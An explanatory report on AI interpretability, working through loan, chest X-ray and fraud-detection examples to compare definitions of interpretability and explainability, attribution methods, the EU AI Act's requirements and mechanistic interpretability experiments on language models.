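# AI interpretability in national security, healthcare, transport and finance

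## Why trained models are opaque and how people try to understand them

AI interpretability is the effort to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The word also means the degree to which people can understand why a system behaves as it does. Interpretability matters most where a mistake can kill, injure or ruin somebody. Military analysts use software that picks out possible targets, hospitals use software that suggests diagnoses, some cars steer themselves, and banks use software to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. Often nobody can explain in useful detail why such a system produced a particular output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of current general-purpose models as poorly understood. A related term, explainability, means the capacity to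 give a particular person a usable account of what a system did, though writers disagree about the boundary between the two terms.

### What training produces

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because someone wrote code for tipping. The developers of a trained model instead choose a form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm sets those numbers from examples.

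The most common type of trained model today is the neural network, which passes data through layers of small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new value. During training, the algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. The result is a list of numbers that can perform the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant, in which the gardener sets the conditions and supplies the trellis but does not decide the shape of the branches. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that sells such models and runs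 one of the larger research programmes on understanding them.

People call a model a black box when they cannot understand it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that their owners keep secret. A court order or a contract can end the secrecy but does not reduce the complexity, so a customer who obtains every weight of a large network may still understand little about why it produced a given output.

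### One loan decision, made two ways

Suppose a lender decides whether to approve small loans using three yes-or-no facts about the applicant. A scorecard for this decision fits in three lines.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debts below a third of yearly income | 1 |
| Same job for two years or more | 1 |

The lender approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant with low debts and a steady job who missed a payment last spring gets 2 points, so the lender refuses her. Anyone can see why, and can also see that lower debts or a steadier job would not have helped, because those two lines together give at most 2 points.

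Now let a very small neural network make the same decision. Write *r* for the clean payment record, *d* for the low debts and *j* for the steady job, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. The network has two neurons, A and B, and combines them into a score *s*:

$$A = \max(0,\; 1.3r + 0.4d + 0.9j - 0.6)$$

$$B = \max(0,\; 0.7r - 0.8d + 0.5j + 0.2)$$

$$s = 1.7A - 0.5B - 1.5$$

The lender approves when *s* is above zero. For the same applicant, *r* is 0 and the other two facts are 1, so A is 0.7, B is 0, and *s* is −0.31. The lender refuses her again. The network and the scorecard give the same decision for all eight possible applicants.

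A reader can see all eleven of the network's numbers but can't tell from any single one that the payment record matters most. A clean record raises the output of both neurons, but B counts against the applicant, so someone who looked only at the path through B would wrongly conclude that the network penalizes a clean record. The effect of each weight depends on the other weights. It also depends on the applicant, because a neuron outputs zero when its total would be negative. For the woman with the missed payment, B contributes nothing.

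A patient reader can still work out what this network does by checking all eight possible applicants with a pencil. With thirty yes-or-no facts there would be more than a billion applicants to check, and large models also have billions of weights. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one can print all of a network's weights along with its activations, the values its neurons take on a given input. The printout is trivially a complete and true explanation, but for anything but the smallest problems it is useless to a human reader.

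A model can be opaque even when nothing in it is random. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network much like the one above and notes that, once the input is fixed, every internal value and the output are fully determined. Someone can know each step of the arithmetic and still not know what the steps are for.

In large networks it is also hard to say what a single neuron stands for. Early researchers hoped to read networks neuron by neuron, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network expresses more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap.

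A model's opacity comes from the size and form of its calculation, not from training alone. Rudin describes algorithms that use data to choose which facts a scorecard includes and how many points each is worth. The result looks like something an official might have drawn up by hand.

### Five ways of understanding a model

An intrinsically interpretable model has a form simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as a scorecard, a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. A reader can see how the model works overall and run any single case through it by hand. Rudin ties the limit on the model's size to human memory, which by the usual estimate handles about seven items at once. Such models take more work to build, because finding a short rule that is also accurate can be a hard computational problem, and because someone who knows the field has to decide what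 counts as simple there.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, without changing the model. It normally explains one output at a time, although analysts can combine many explanations to describe the model as a whole. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the two best-known methods. LIME tests inputs close to the real one and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP treats the inputs as players in a game and divides the output among them as winnings. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which colours the pixels that contributed most. Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

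A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed a particular output. In Rudin's example, an applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Such an explanation need not reveal anything about the model's inner workings, which suits companies that want to keep them private. The same output can have several correct counterfactual explanations. An applicant to the invented lender with a clean record, high debts and a new job gets 2 points, but would have got the loan with either lower debts or a longer time in the job. A letter that mentions only her debts is accurate but leaves out an option she might have preferred.

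Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations and tests explanations of them by intervening on the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe its guiding question as how a model solves a general class of problems, so it aims to explain the whole model, though a researcher may begin by tracing one output. In the small loan network, setting neuron B to zero for every applicant changes none of the eight decisions, but setting neuron A to zero makes the lender refuse everyone. The decisions therefore depend on A, which is not obvious from the list of weights. In large models, researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which are the routes by which some features activate others. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Dallas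 activates one for Texas, which then helps to activate one for Austin.

Reading a chain of thought is possible only with language models that write out reasoning before they answer. Developers have recently improved performance considerably by letting models use more computing power on this intermediate reasoning. People read the chain of thought to learn what reasoning led to a particular answer. This is the only one of the five approaches that needs no special tools or training. But the network also produces the chain of thought, and the calculation behind each word of it remains hidden.

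### Who wants to know

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without naming who has to interpret it. Five kinds of recipient recur in military, medical, transport and financial settings. The times in the table are rough.

| Recipient | Question | Time to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds and maintains the system | Where does it go wrong, and what should I change? | Weeks or months, and again at each update |
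| Certifier or validator, who checks it independently | Is there enough evidence to allow this use? | A review period, usually before use begins |
| Operator, who works with its outputs | Should I act on this one? | Seconds at the wheel, minutes or more in a clinic |
| Affected person, about whom it helps to decide | Why did this happen to me, and can I contest or change it? | Days or weeks, often up to a deadline |
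| Investigator, who looks into a failure or complaint | What caused this? | Months, after the event |

A single event can involve all of them. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, a military force uses a system to find and recognise a target. Contractors build the system, analysts run it, a mission commander gives the order based on its output, and a tribunal may later examine that order. Tomsett and colleagues count the analysts and the commander as separate roles, but "operator" covers both in the table. The affected person is the target, who would want an explanation to learn how to avoid detection. The conflict is milder in lending, where an applicant wants to know how to get a better score and the lender worries that a well-informed applicant could game the scoring system.

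Certifiers and investigators need material that the other recipients may never see. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The engineering body IEEE has since ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). At the standard's lowest level of transparency, a certifier gets documents that show how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels may require the source code and, for systems that learn, details of where the training data came from. An accident investigator needs the sequence of events and, ideally, a trace of the system's internal decision-making just before the accident. Winfield and colleagues compare this with an aircraft's flight recorder. Having months to analyse an accident is of little help if the system saved nothing at the time.

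The right kind of explanation depends heavily on how much time its reader has. Phillips and colleagues contrast a tornado warning with a report for someone debugging a system. The warning rightly gives almost no reasons, because people have to act at once. The debugging report can be long and technical because its reader has the time and training to follow it. A driver deciding whether to take the wheel also needs a brief explanation, however much detail the engineers could supply.

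Still, roles are a rough guide. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. A patient may be a statistician, and a doctor who operates a diagnostic system may know nothing about machine learning.

### True explanations and convincing ones

Any of these people can receive a false explanation that satisfies them. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing its reader finds it. Suppose the lender's network also received each applicant's postcode and refused people mainly because of it. "You missed a payment" would then be a highly plausible but unfaithful explanation for the woman who had missed one. An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was wrong, as long as it accurately describes how the model reached that decision.

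Sheh and Monteath think that how faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. If a service robot takes an odd route, an explanation that its owner can accept and that fits the robot's usual behaviour may be good enough, perhaps even better than the true one. For an accident inquiry or a legal compliance check, they want the real reason, and they warn that readers may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given. Researchers have devised tests to distinguish the two, with mixed success.

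Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the habit behind it, automation bias, as a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny. An explanation can reduce overreliance or increase it. A doctor who reads that a diagnosis rests on a mark left by the scanner has a reason to reject it, but a fluent and plausible paragraph supporting the same diagnosis may persuade her to stop checking.

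## What interpretability and explainability mean

Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers use the word "interpretability" in different senses, and what some of them call interpretability others call explainability. If a radiologist asks a vendor whether a model that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia is interpretable, the vendor could honestly answer yes or no, depending on the definition. A hospital that writes either word into a contract without defining it may buy a system that doesn't provide what it wanted.

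### Mechanism and meaning

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. It defines interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of what the system was designed to do. Explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

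For the chest X-ray, an explanation in this sense would describe how the network computed the score of 0.8 from the pixels, including which regions raised the score and how the layers processed them. An interpretation might be: "Four in five patients with scores like this had pneumonia, so a radiologist should look at the scan before this patient goes home." The radiologist can act on this without knowing anything about neural networks.

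The distinction has a basis in psychology. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reviews experiments on how people take in numbers and relies mainly on fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people store the same information in several forms at once, from exact figures to a bare gist such as "some risk" or "no risk", and prefer to decide using the least precise form that still separates their options. In one of the paper's examples, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial. The explanation lists the model's coefficients, the patient's symptoms and the arithmetic that combines them. The interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

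On this view, more detail can make a system less interpretable. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people used a transparent model with only a few inputs. The transparency did not improve their predictions, and it may have made them worse at correcting the model's errors because they had too much to take in.

NIST's definition also allows a system to count as interpretable while remaining a black box. A hospital could write the sentence about four in five patients from the model's past record alone. The sentence might still be true if the network were responding to a mark left by the scanner, and the radiologist could not tell this from reading it.

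NIST's own publications do not keep the two terms apart. Phillips and colleagues, whose co-authors include Broniatowski, set out four principles for an explainable system:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended reader understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was built for, and only when it is confident enough.

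A viewer that highlights a patch of lung meets the first principle even if it highlights the wrong patch, because that principle sets no standard of quality. It meets the third only if the patch drove the score. To meet the fourth, the system should decline to score an X-ray of a knee. A printout of the network's weights would fail the second principle, since no radiologist could understand it. Under the 2023 definition, though, the printout represents the mechanism, and the radiologist's difficulty is a problem of interpretability. NIST is now revising the framework, but the 2023 wording stands until the new version appears.

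### A readable model or a second model

For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose designers constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people already know about the field. A lender might, for instance, require that a risk score never fall as missed payments rise. Rudin says no single definition suits every field and describes a spectrum, from models whose inputs a person can grasp all together to models with a single light constraint. In the usage Rudin criticises, an explanation is a separate model meant to replicate most of what a black box does.

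Rudin's main objection follows from that definition. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation in any given case.

An explanation model can mislead even when its predictions closely match the original model's, because it may use different information. A second model might reproduce the pneumonia scores fairly well from patients' ages, because older people get pneumonia more often, although the network never receives anyone's age. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, an explanation model could use race to reproduce the re-arrest predictions of a black box that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin prefers to call such models summaries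 of predictions.

This objection is strongest against methods that imitate the black box. It has less force against a narrower statement such as "without this shadow the score would have been 0.3", which is about one scan and which someone can check by editing the image and rerunning the network. Phillips and colleagues also allow an accurate explanation to omit detail, as a neuroscience professor does when describing a finding to friends. Rudin's argument establishes that no explanation can be both complete and simpler than the model, but not that every short explanation is false.

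An interpretable model for X-rays can't be a scorecard over pixels, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. One alternative is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts findings that radiologists have names for and then works out the diagnosis from those findings alone. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built one in which a radiologist specified which diseases can produce which findings. The probability that a finding *c* appears is

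$$P(c) = 1 - (1-\lambda)\prod_{j}(1-\eta_{j})$$

where the product runs over the diseases the patient has, η<sub>j</sub> is the strength with which disease *j* produces the finding, and λ covers findings with no disease in the model behind them.

With invented numbers, such a model can produce the 0.8. Let the finding be consolidation, in which fluid replaces air in part of the lung. Set η for pneumonia to 0.8 and λ to 0.05. A patient with pneumonia then shows consolidation with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81, and a patient without it with probability 0.05. If 20% of the patients who get this scan have pneumonia and the scan shows consolidation, Bayes' rule gives

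$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.81}{0.2 \times 0.81 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.162}{0.202} \approx 0.80$$

A radiologist can question each of these numbers. At a hospital where only 5% of such patients have pneumonia, the same finding gives a probability of 0.46, and she can see why. But a neural network still determines whether the scan shows consolidation, and that step is as opaque as before, so the model is interpretable only from the finding to the diagnosis.

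### Whether interpretable models predict worse

Rudin rejects the common assumption that a model must give up accuracy to become interpretable, mainly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or blood pressure. Once such data is properly prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find problems in the data, and the most accurate final models were simple ones. In another of Rudin's examples, a model of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts that needs more than 130 factors.

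Later work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe that study as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though the 2025 study concentrates on one family of models.

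Billa and colleagues ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the two methods that usually did best were a modern kind of additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. On yes-or-no tasks, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. The comparison included only interpretable methods, so it can't show whether a neural network would have done better. It suggests that a lender who tries one simple model and finds it inaccurate should try several others before turning to a black box. However, methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

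Additive models do worse when inputs matter mainly in combination, as when a drug is dangerous only to people with kidney disease who also take a second drug. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

The evidence for images is mixed. Rudin claimed only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that forcing a model to rely on named concepts often makes it less accurate than an opaque one. Some designers narrow this gap by adding unnamed neurons that carry extra information past the concepts, but part of the prediction then depends on information nobody can interpret. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from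 Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) compares several such methods and reports that accuracy rose in all of them as the explanations became less concise.

Rafferty and colleagues found the opposite on about 40,000 chest X-rays. They measured how reliably each model ranks a scan with a disease above one without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their model scored 0.797, against 0.683 for a standard network that went straight from image to diagnosis. Removing the radiologist's constraints lowered their model's score to 0.763, which suggests that the medical knowledge helped. But the researchers extracted both the findings and the diagnoses by matching phrases in the same written reports, so the model may partly have learned which phrases radiologists use together. They also compared their model with only one opaque network. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of model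 would have to test both on its own scans.

### Interpretability as the study of internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "interpretability" to mean a scientific activity. With the chest X-ray, they might look for a combination of neurons that responds to consolidation, suppress it and see whether the model's output falls from 0.8. The result would be evidence about the mechanism, so it belongs to what NIST calls explainability. It may not help a radiologist decide what to do about the patient. Unlike Rudin, these researchers try to understand a finished black box instead of replacing it with a simpler model.

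*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto, reverses NIST's labels. It uses "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model functions internally, and "explainability" to mean understanding why it made a particular decision.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a small interview study, found similar usage. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software. The participant list has ten from industry and five from universities, although the paper elsewhere counts nine and six. Ten of the 15 tied interpretability to the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten tied explainability to the model's outputs and decisions. Seven called the terms interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have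 tied interpretability to the model itself. The academics reportedly varied more in their usage than the people from industry. Interviews with 15 specialists in one field can't show how radiologists or bank supervisors use the words, but they do suggest that an engineer asked for interpretability may look for something other than what NIST means by it.

### International standards and the EU AI Act

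The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as an AI system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A highlighted patch of lung could meet this definition if the patch influenced the score and the radiologist understood the highlighting. The definition therefore covers both the mechanism and the reader's understanding, which NIST's framework treats separately. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers objectives and approaches for both explainability and interpretability.

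The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, relies on both ideas but defines neither term. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The hospital is the deployer of the X-ray model, and the model's instructions must cover its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. This is close to interpretability in NIST's sense, because the hospital has to know what it can use a score of 0.8 for.

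Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's internal workings.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and they expect the resulting liability risk to deter investment. They quote the European Commission's 2021 draft rather than the final law (Article 13 refers to "users" in the draft and "deployers" in the law), but the final law doesn't define the three terms either. The terms are hard to define, and their own paper describes interpretability both as an AI system's capacity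 to model cause and effect in a way people readily understand and as the extent to which experts can understand an algorithm's outputs.

The four domains come under the Act to very different degrees. The table follows the text that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Use of AI | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | No | No |
| Diagnostic model that an outside body must assess as a medical device | Yes | No |
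| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Yes |
| Safety component in a car or aircraft | Not directly; left to vehicle and aviation law | No |
| Safety component in the management of road traffic | Yes | No |
| Assessment of a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Yes |

A loan applicant could use Article 86 against a bank, but the patient with the 0.8 can't use it against the hospital, because the right covers only systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. Diagnostic devices count as high-risk through a separate provision on regulated products. Other laws may still entitle the patient to an explanation.

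Article 13 does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Opposite verdicts on the same system

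The disagreement matters when a buyer has to choose between, say, two products that both give the X-ray a score of 0.8. Product A is a large neural network. Its screen also shows that four in five patients with such scores had pneumonia and that a radiologist should read the scan the same day. Product B uses six measurements entered by the radiologist, multiplies each by a fixed weight and shows the arithmetic. It comes with no information about what the score is for or how often it is right.

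| Definition | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: interpretability | Yes | No |
| NIST: explainability | No | Yes |
| Rudin: interpretable model | No | Yes |
| Ramachandram and colleagues: interpretability | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989: explainability | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13: deployer can interpret the output | Probably, with full instructions | Probably not |

NIST's definition would lead a hospital that wants an interpretable system to buy A, while Rudin's would lead it to buy B. Users of A would have trouble noticing if the network had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. Users of B could see every step of the calculation but might take an output of 0.8 to mean near-certainty even if the formula is often wrong.

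### One word for several properties

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that such confusion is to be expected because "interpretability" covers several distinct properties. Three of them are kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding how the training method behaves, for example by proving that it will always reach the same solution. Post hoc interpretability, by contrast, covers useful information about a model, even if that information doesn't reveal how the model works.

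A model can have some of these properties but not others. For example, a formula with thousands of inputs may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even a small formula can mislead someone who reads its weights one by one. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu risk partly from whether a person has been vaccinated. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If it leaves those out, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, presumably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) identifies a related problem in additive models, where different sets of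 curves can produce the same predictions. In the simplest case, adding 5 to the whole curve for age and subtracting 5 from the whole curve for temperature leaves every prediction the same but makes age seem to contribute more. The paper urges restraint in calling such models suitable for safety-critical use.

Lipton also points out an inconsistency in how people compare machines with human experts. Some writers call human decision-makers interpretable because they can explain what they did. A radiologist, for example, is interpretable only post hoc, because nobody can step through the calculations in the radiologist's brain. Anyone who accepts the radiologist's explanation needs a further reason to reject the same kind of explanation from a machine.

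Lipton's examples show that calling a model "interpretable" is too vague to check without further detail. People need not abandon the word, since Rudin's scorecards are still easier to follow than large networks, and Lipton's objection to linear models and trees applies mainly to big ones. But a specific claim needs more detail. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition but offers a useful template, in which an explanation is information that helps a member of some group understand a particular thing, in a particular context and for a particular goal. For the X-ray, that might be information that helps an emergency radiologist on a night shift understand why this scan scored 0.8, to decide whether to overrule the model. A developer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts would fill in the template differently.

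The rest of this report uses "interpretability" in its broad sense of how well people can understand a system's behaviour, which covers all of Lipton's properties. "Explainability" depends on what a particular person can use. If researchers find the neurons that respond to consolidation, the X-ray network becomes more interpretable. It becomes more explainable to the radiologist only if someone turns the finding into an explanation that helps her read the scan.

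## How to tell whether an explanation is true of the model

Asking readers whether an explanation makes sense tests only its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires comparing it with the model, usually by changing something and running the model again. Even when the model has only two inputs, the result can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what the test measured.

### Dividing the credit between two inputs

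Suppose a bank's software flags a payment as possible fraud if it is unusually large, if the payee is new, or both. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the output is 1 if either input is 1. A customer sends an unusually large payment to a new payee, so the inputs are (1, 1) and the software flags the payment. How much did each fact matter?

The obvious test, removing one input at a time, can miss the reasons for an output when either of two inputs is enough on its own. Here, the model would still have flagged a small payment to the new payee or a large payment to a familiar one. The test therefore gives both the payment's size and the payee's newness an importance of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the flag.

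Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates, give a different answer. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026), a review of the field's methods and policies, sets out the formula for the importance of input *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs and *S* is a group of them that doesn't include *i*. The term *f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the others are set to a baseline, which is 0 in this example. The bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. If the inputs are added one by one in a random order, the fraction is the chance that the inputs added before *i* are exactly those in *S*.

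With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a chance of one half. For the size of the payment, the formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{large}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$$

The new payee also gets 0.5. The two values add up to 1, which is the difference between the output for this payment and the output at the baseline. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

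The zeros and the halves are both correct. A zero means that the fact made no difference when the other was present. The 0.5 is the average of that zero and 1, the effect of adding the fact when the other is absent. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't mean that removing the fact would halve the output. The zeros are more useful to a customer who wants to avoid the flag, because changing only one of the two facts wouldn't help. But they would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know which facts the software uses at all.

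Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Suppose an analyst decides that a typical payment goes to a new payee and sets that baseline to 1. The software would then flag the baseline payment too. There would be no difference left to divide, so both values would become 0.

LIME's simple model is a weighted sum of the inputs. When fitting this model, LIME gives less weight to cases further from the real one. Each fact gets a coefficient of 0.5 if all four possible payments have equal weight, but one third if each change from the real payment halves a case's weight.

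A third method, integrated gradients, moves the inputs gradually from the baseline *x*′ to their real values *x* and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients need a model that also gives outputs for values between 0 and 1, as neural networks do. If *a* stands for the large payment and *b* for the new payee, the formulas *a* + *b* − *ab* and *a* + *b*²(1 − *a*) both reproduce the bank's rule exactly on all four real cases. Integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each input under the first formula, but 2/3 to *a* and 1/3 to *b* under the second. The difference comes entirely from how the formulas behave at in-between values, which no real payment has.

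| Method | Large payment | New payee |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, both baselines 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, payee baseline 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, weight halves with each change | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients, second formula | 2/3 | 1/3 |

None of these rows contains a mistake, so a lender that turns such numbers into reasons for refusing credit has made a choice that the applicant never sees. With thirty inputs, calculating an exact Shapley value for each one requires more than 500 million groups of inputs, so software usually estimates it from a sample. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* adds that slight changes to the input can alter attributions, and that people can manipulate some explanation methods to make an unfair model look fair.

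### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

An image has too many pixels for anyone to check the attributions by hand. A saliency map that highlights the patch of lung where a radiologist would look can be convincing without revealing anything about the network, because a method that only traced the edges in the image would often highlight sensible places too.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. They computed the map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and computed the map again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so if the map barely changes, it can't have been showing that learning. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared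 its maps with those of a properly trained network. Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map after the weights were randomised.

Later researchers found the results harder to interpret than they had first seemed. Whether a method passes depends partly on how one measures the similarity of two maps, and a very noisy method can score well because its maps change whenever anything changes. A method can also pass because its maps depend on the trained weights, yet still highlight the wrong region.

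A more direct check is to blank out the highlighted region and see whether the network's output falls. This has the same weakness as removing one input at a time. If an X-ray shows shadows in both lungs and either is enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia, blanking out one doesn't lower the output. An X-ray with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the square itself. Clinical tests are needed to find out whether maps that pass these checks help doctors.

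### Changing a network from the inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make their changes inside the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a good example, which uses the company's language model, Claude. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers 8. It seems to need the idea of a spider to get there, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The test has four steps:

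1. Find a candidate. The researchers look for a pattern of activations linked to "spider" and find one partway through the network.
2. Make a prediction. If the model uses this pattern to look up the number of legs, then putting the pattern for "ant" in its place should change the answer to 6.
3. Intervene. They swap the two patterns, leave all other activations alone at that point and let the network finish.
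4. Compare the result with the prediction. The model answers 6.

This is persuasive because the prediction was exact. If the researchers had only suppressed the spider pattern and got a wrong answer, they might just have damaged the network.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), explains how they find the patterns. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, it uses a table of numbers

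$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the word at position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Each entry records how much a tiny nudge to an activation in that layer changes the final layer, averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts. Combining this table with the network's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives one pattern per word in the model's vocabulary. The pattern for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Averaging matters because the aim is to find what the model could say, even if it isn't about to say it.

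The swap is simple arithmetic. If *v* is the pattern for a word and *c* is how strongly it is present, the new activations are

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

so the two patterns exchange strengths.

On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken middle step like this one, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, animal, month or number for another and asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital or language. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The method worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred when the original word had appeared only weakly in the J-lens.

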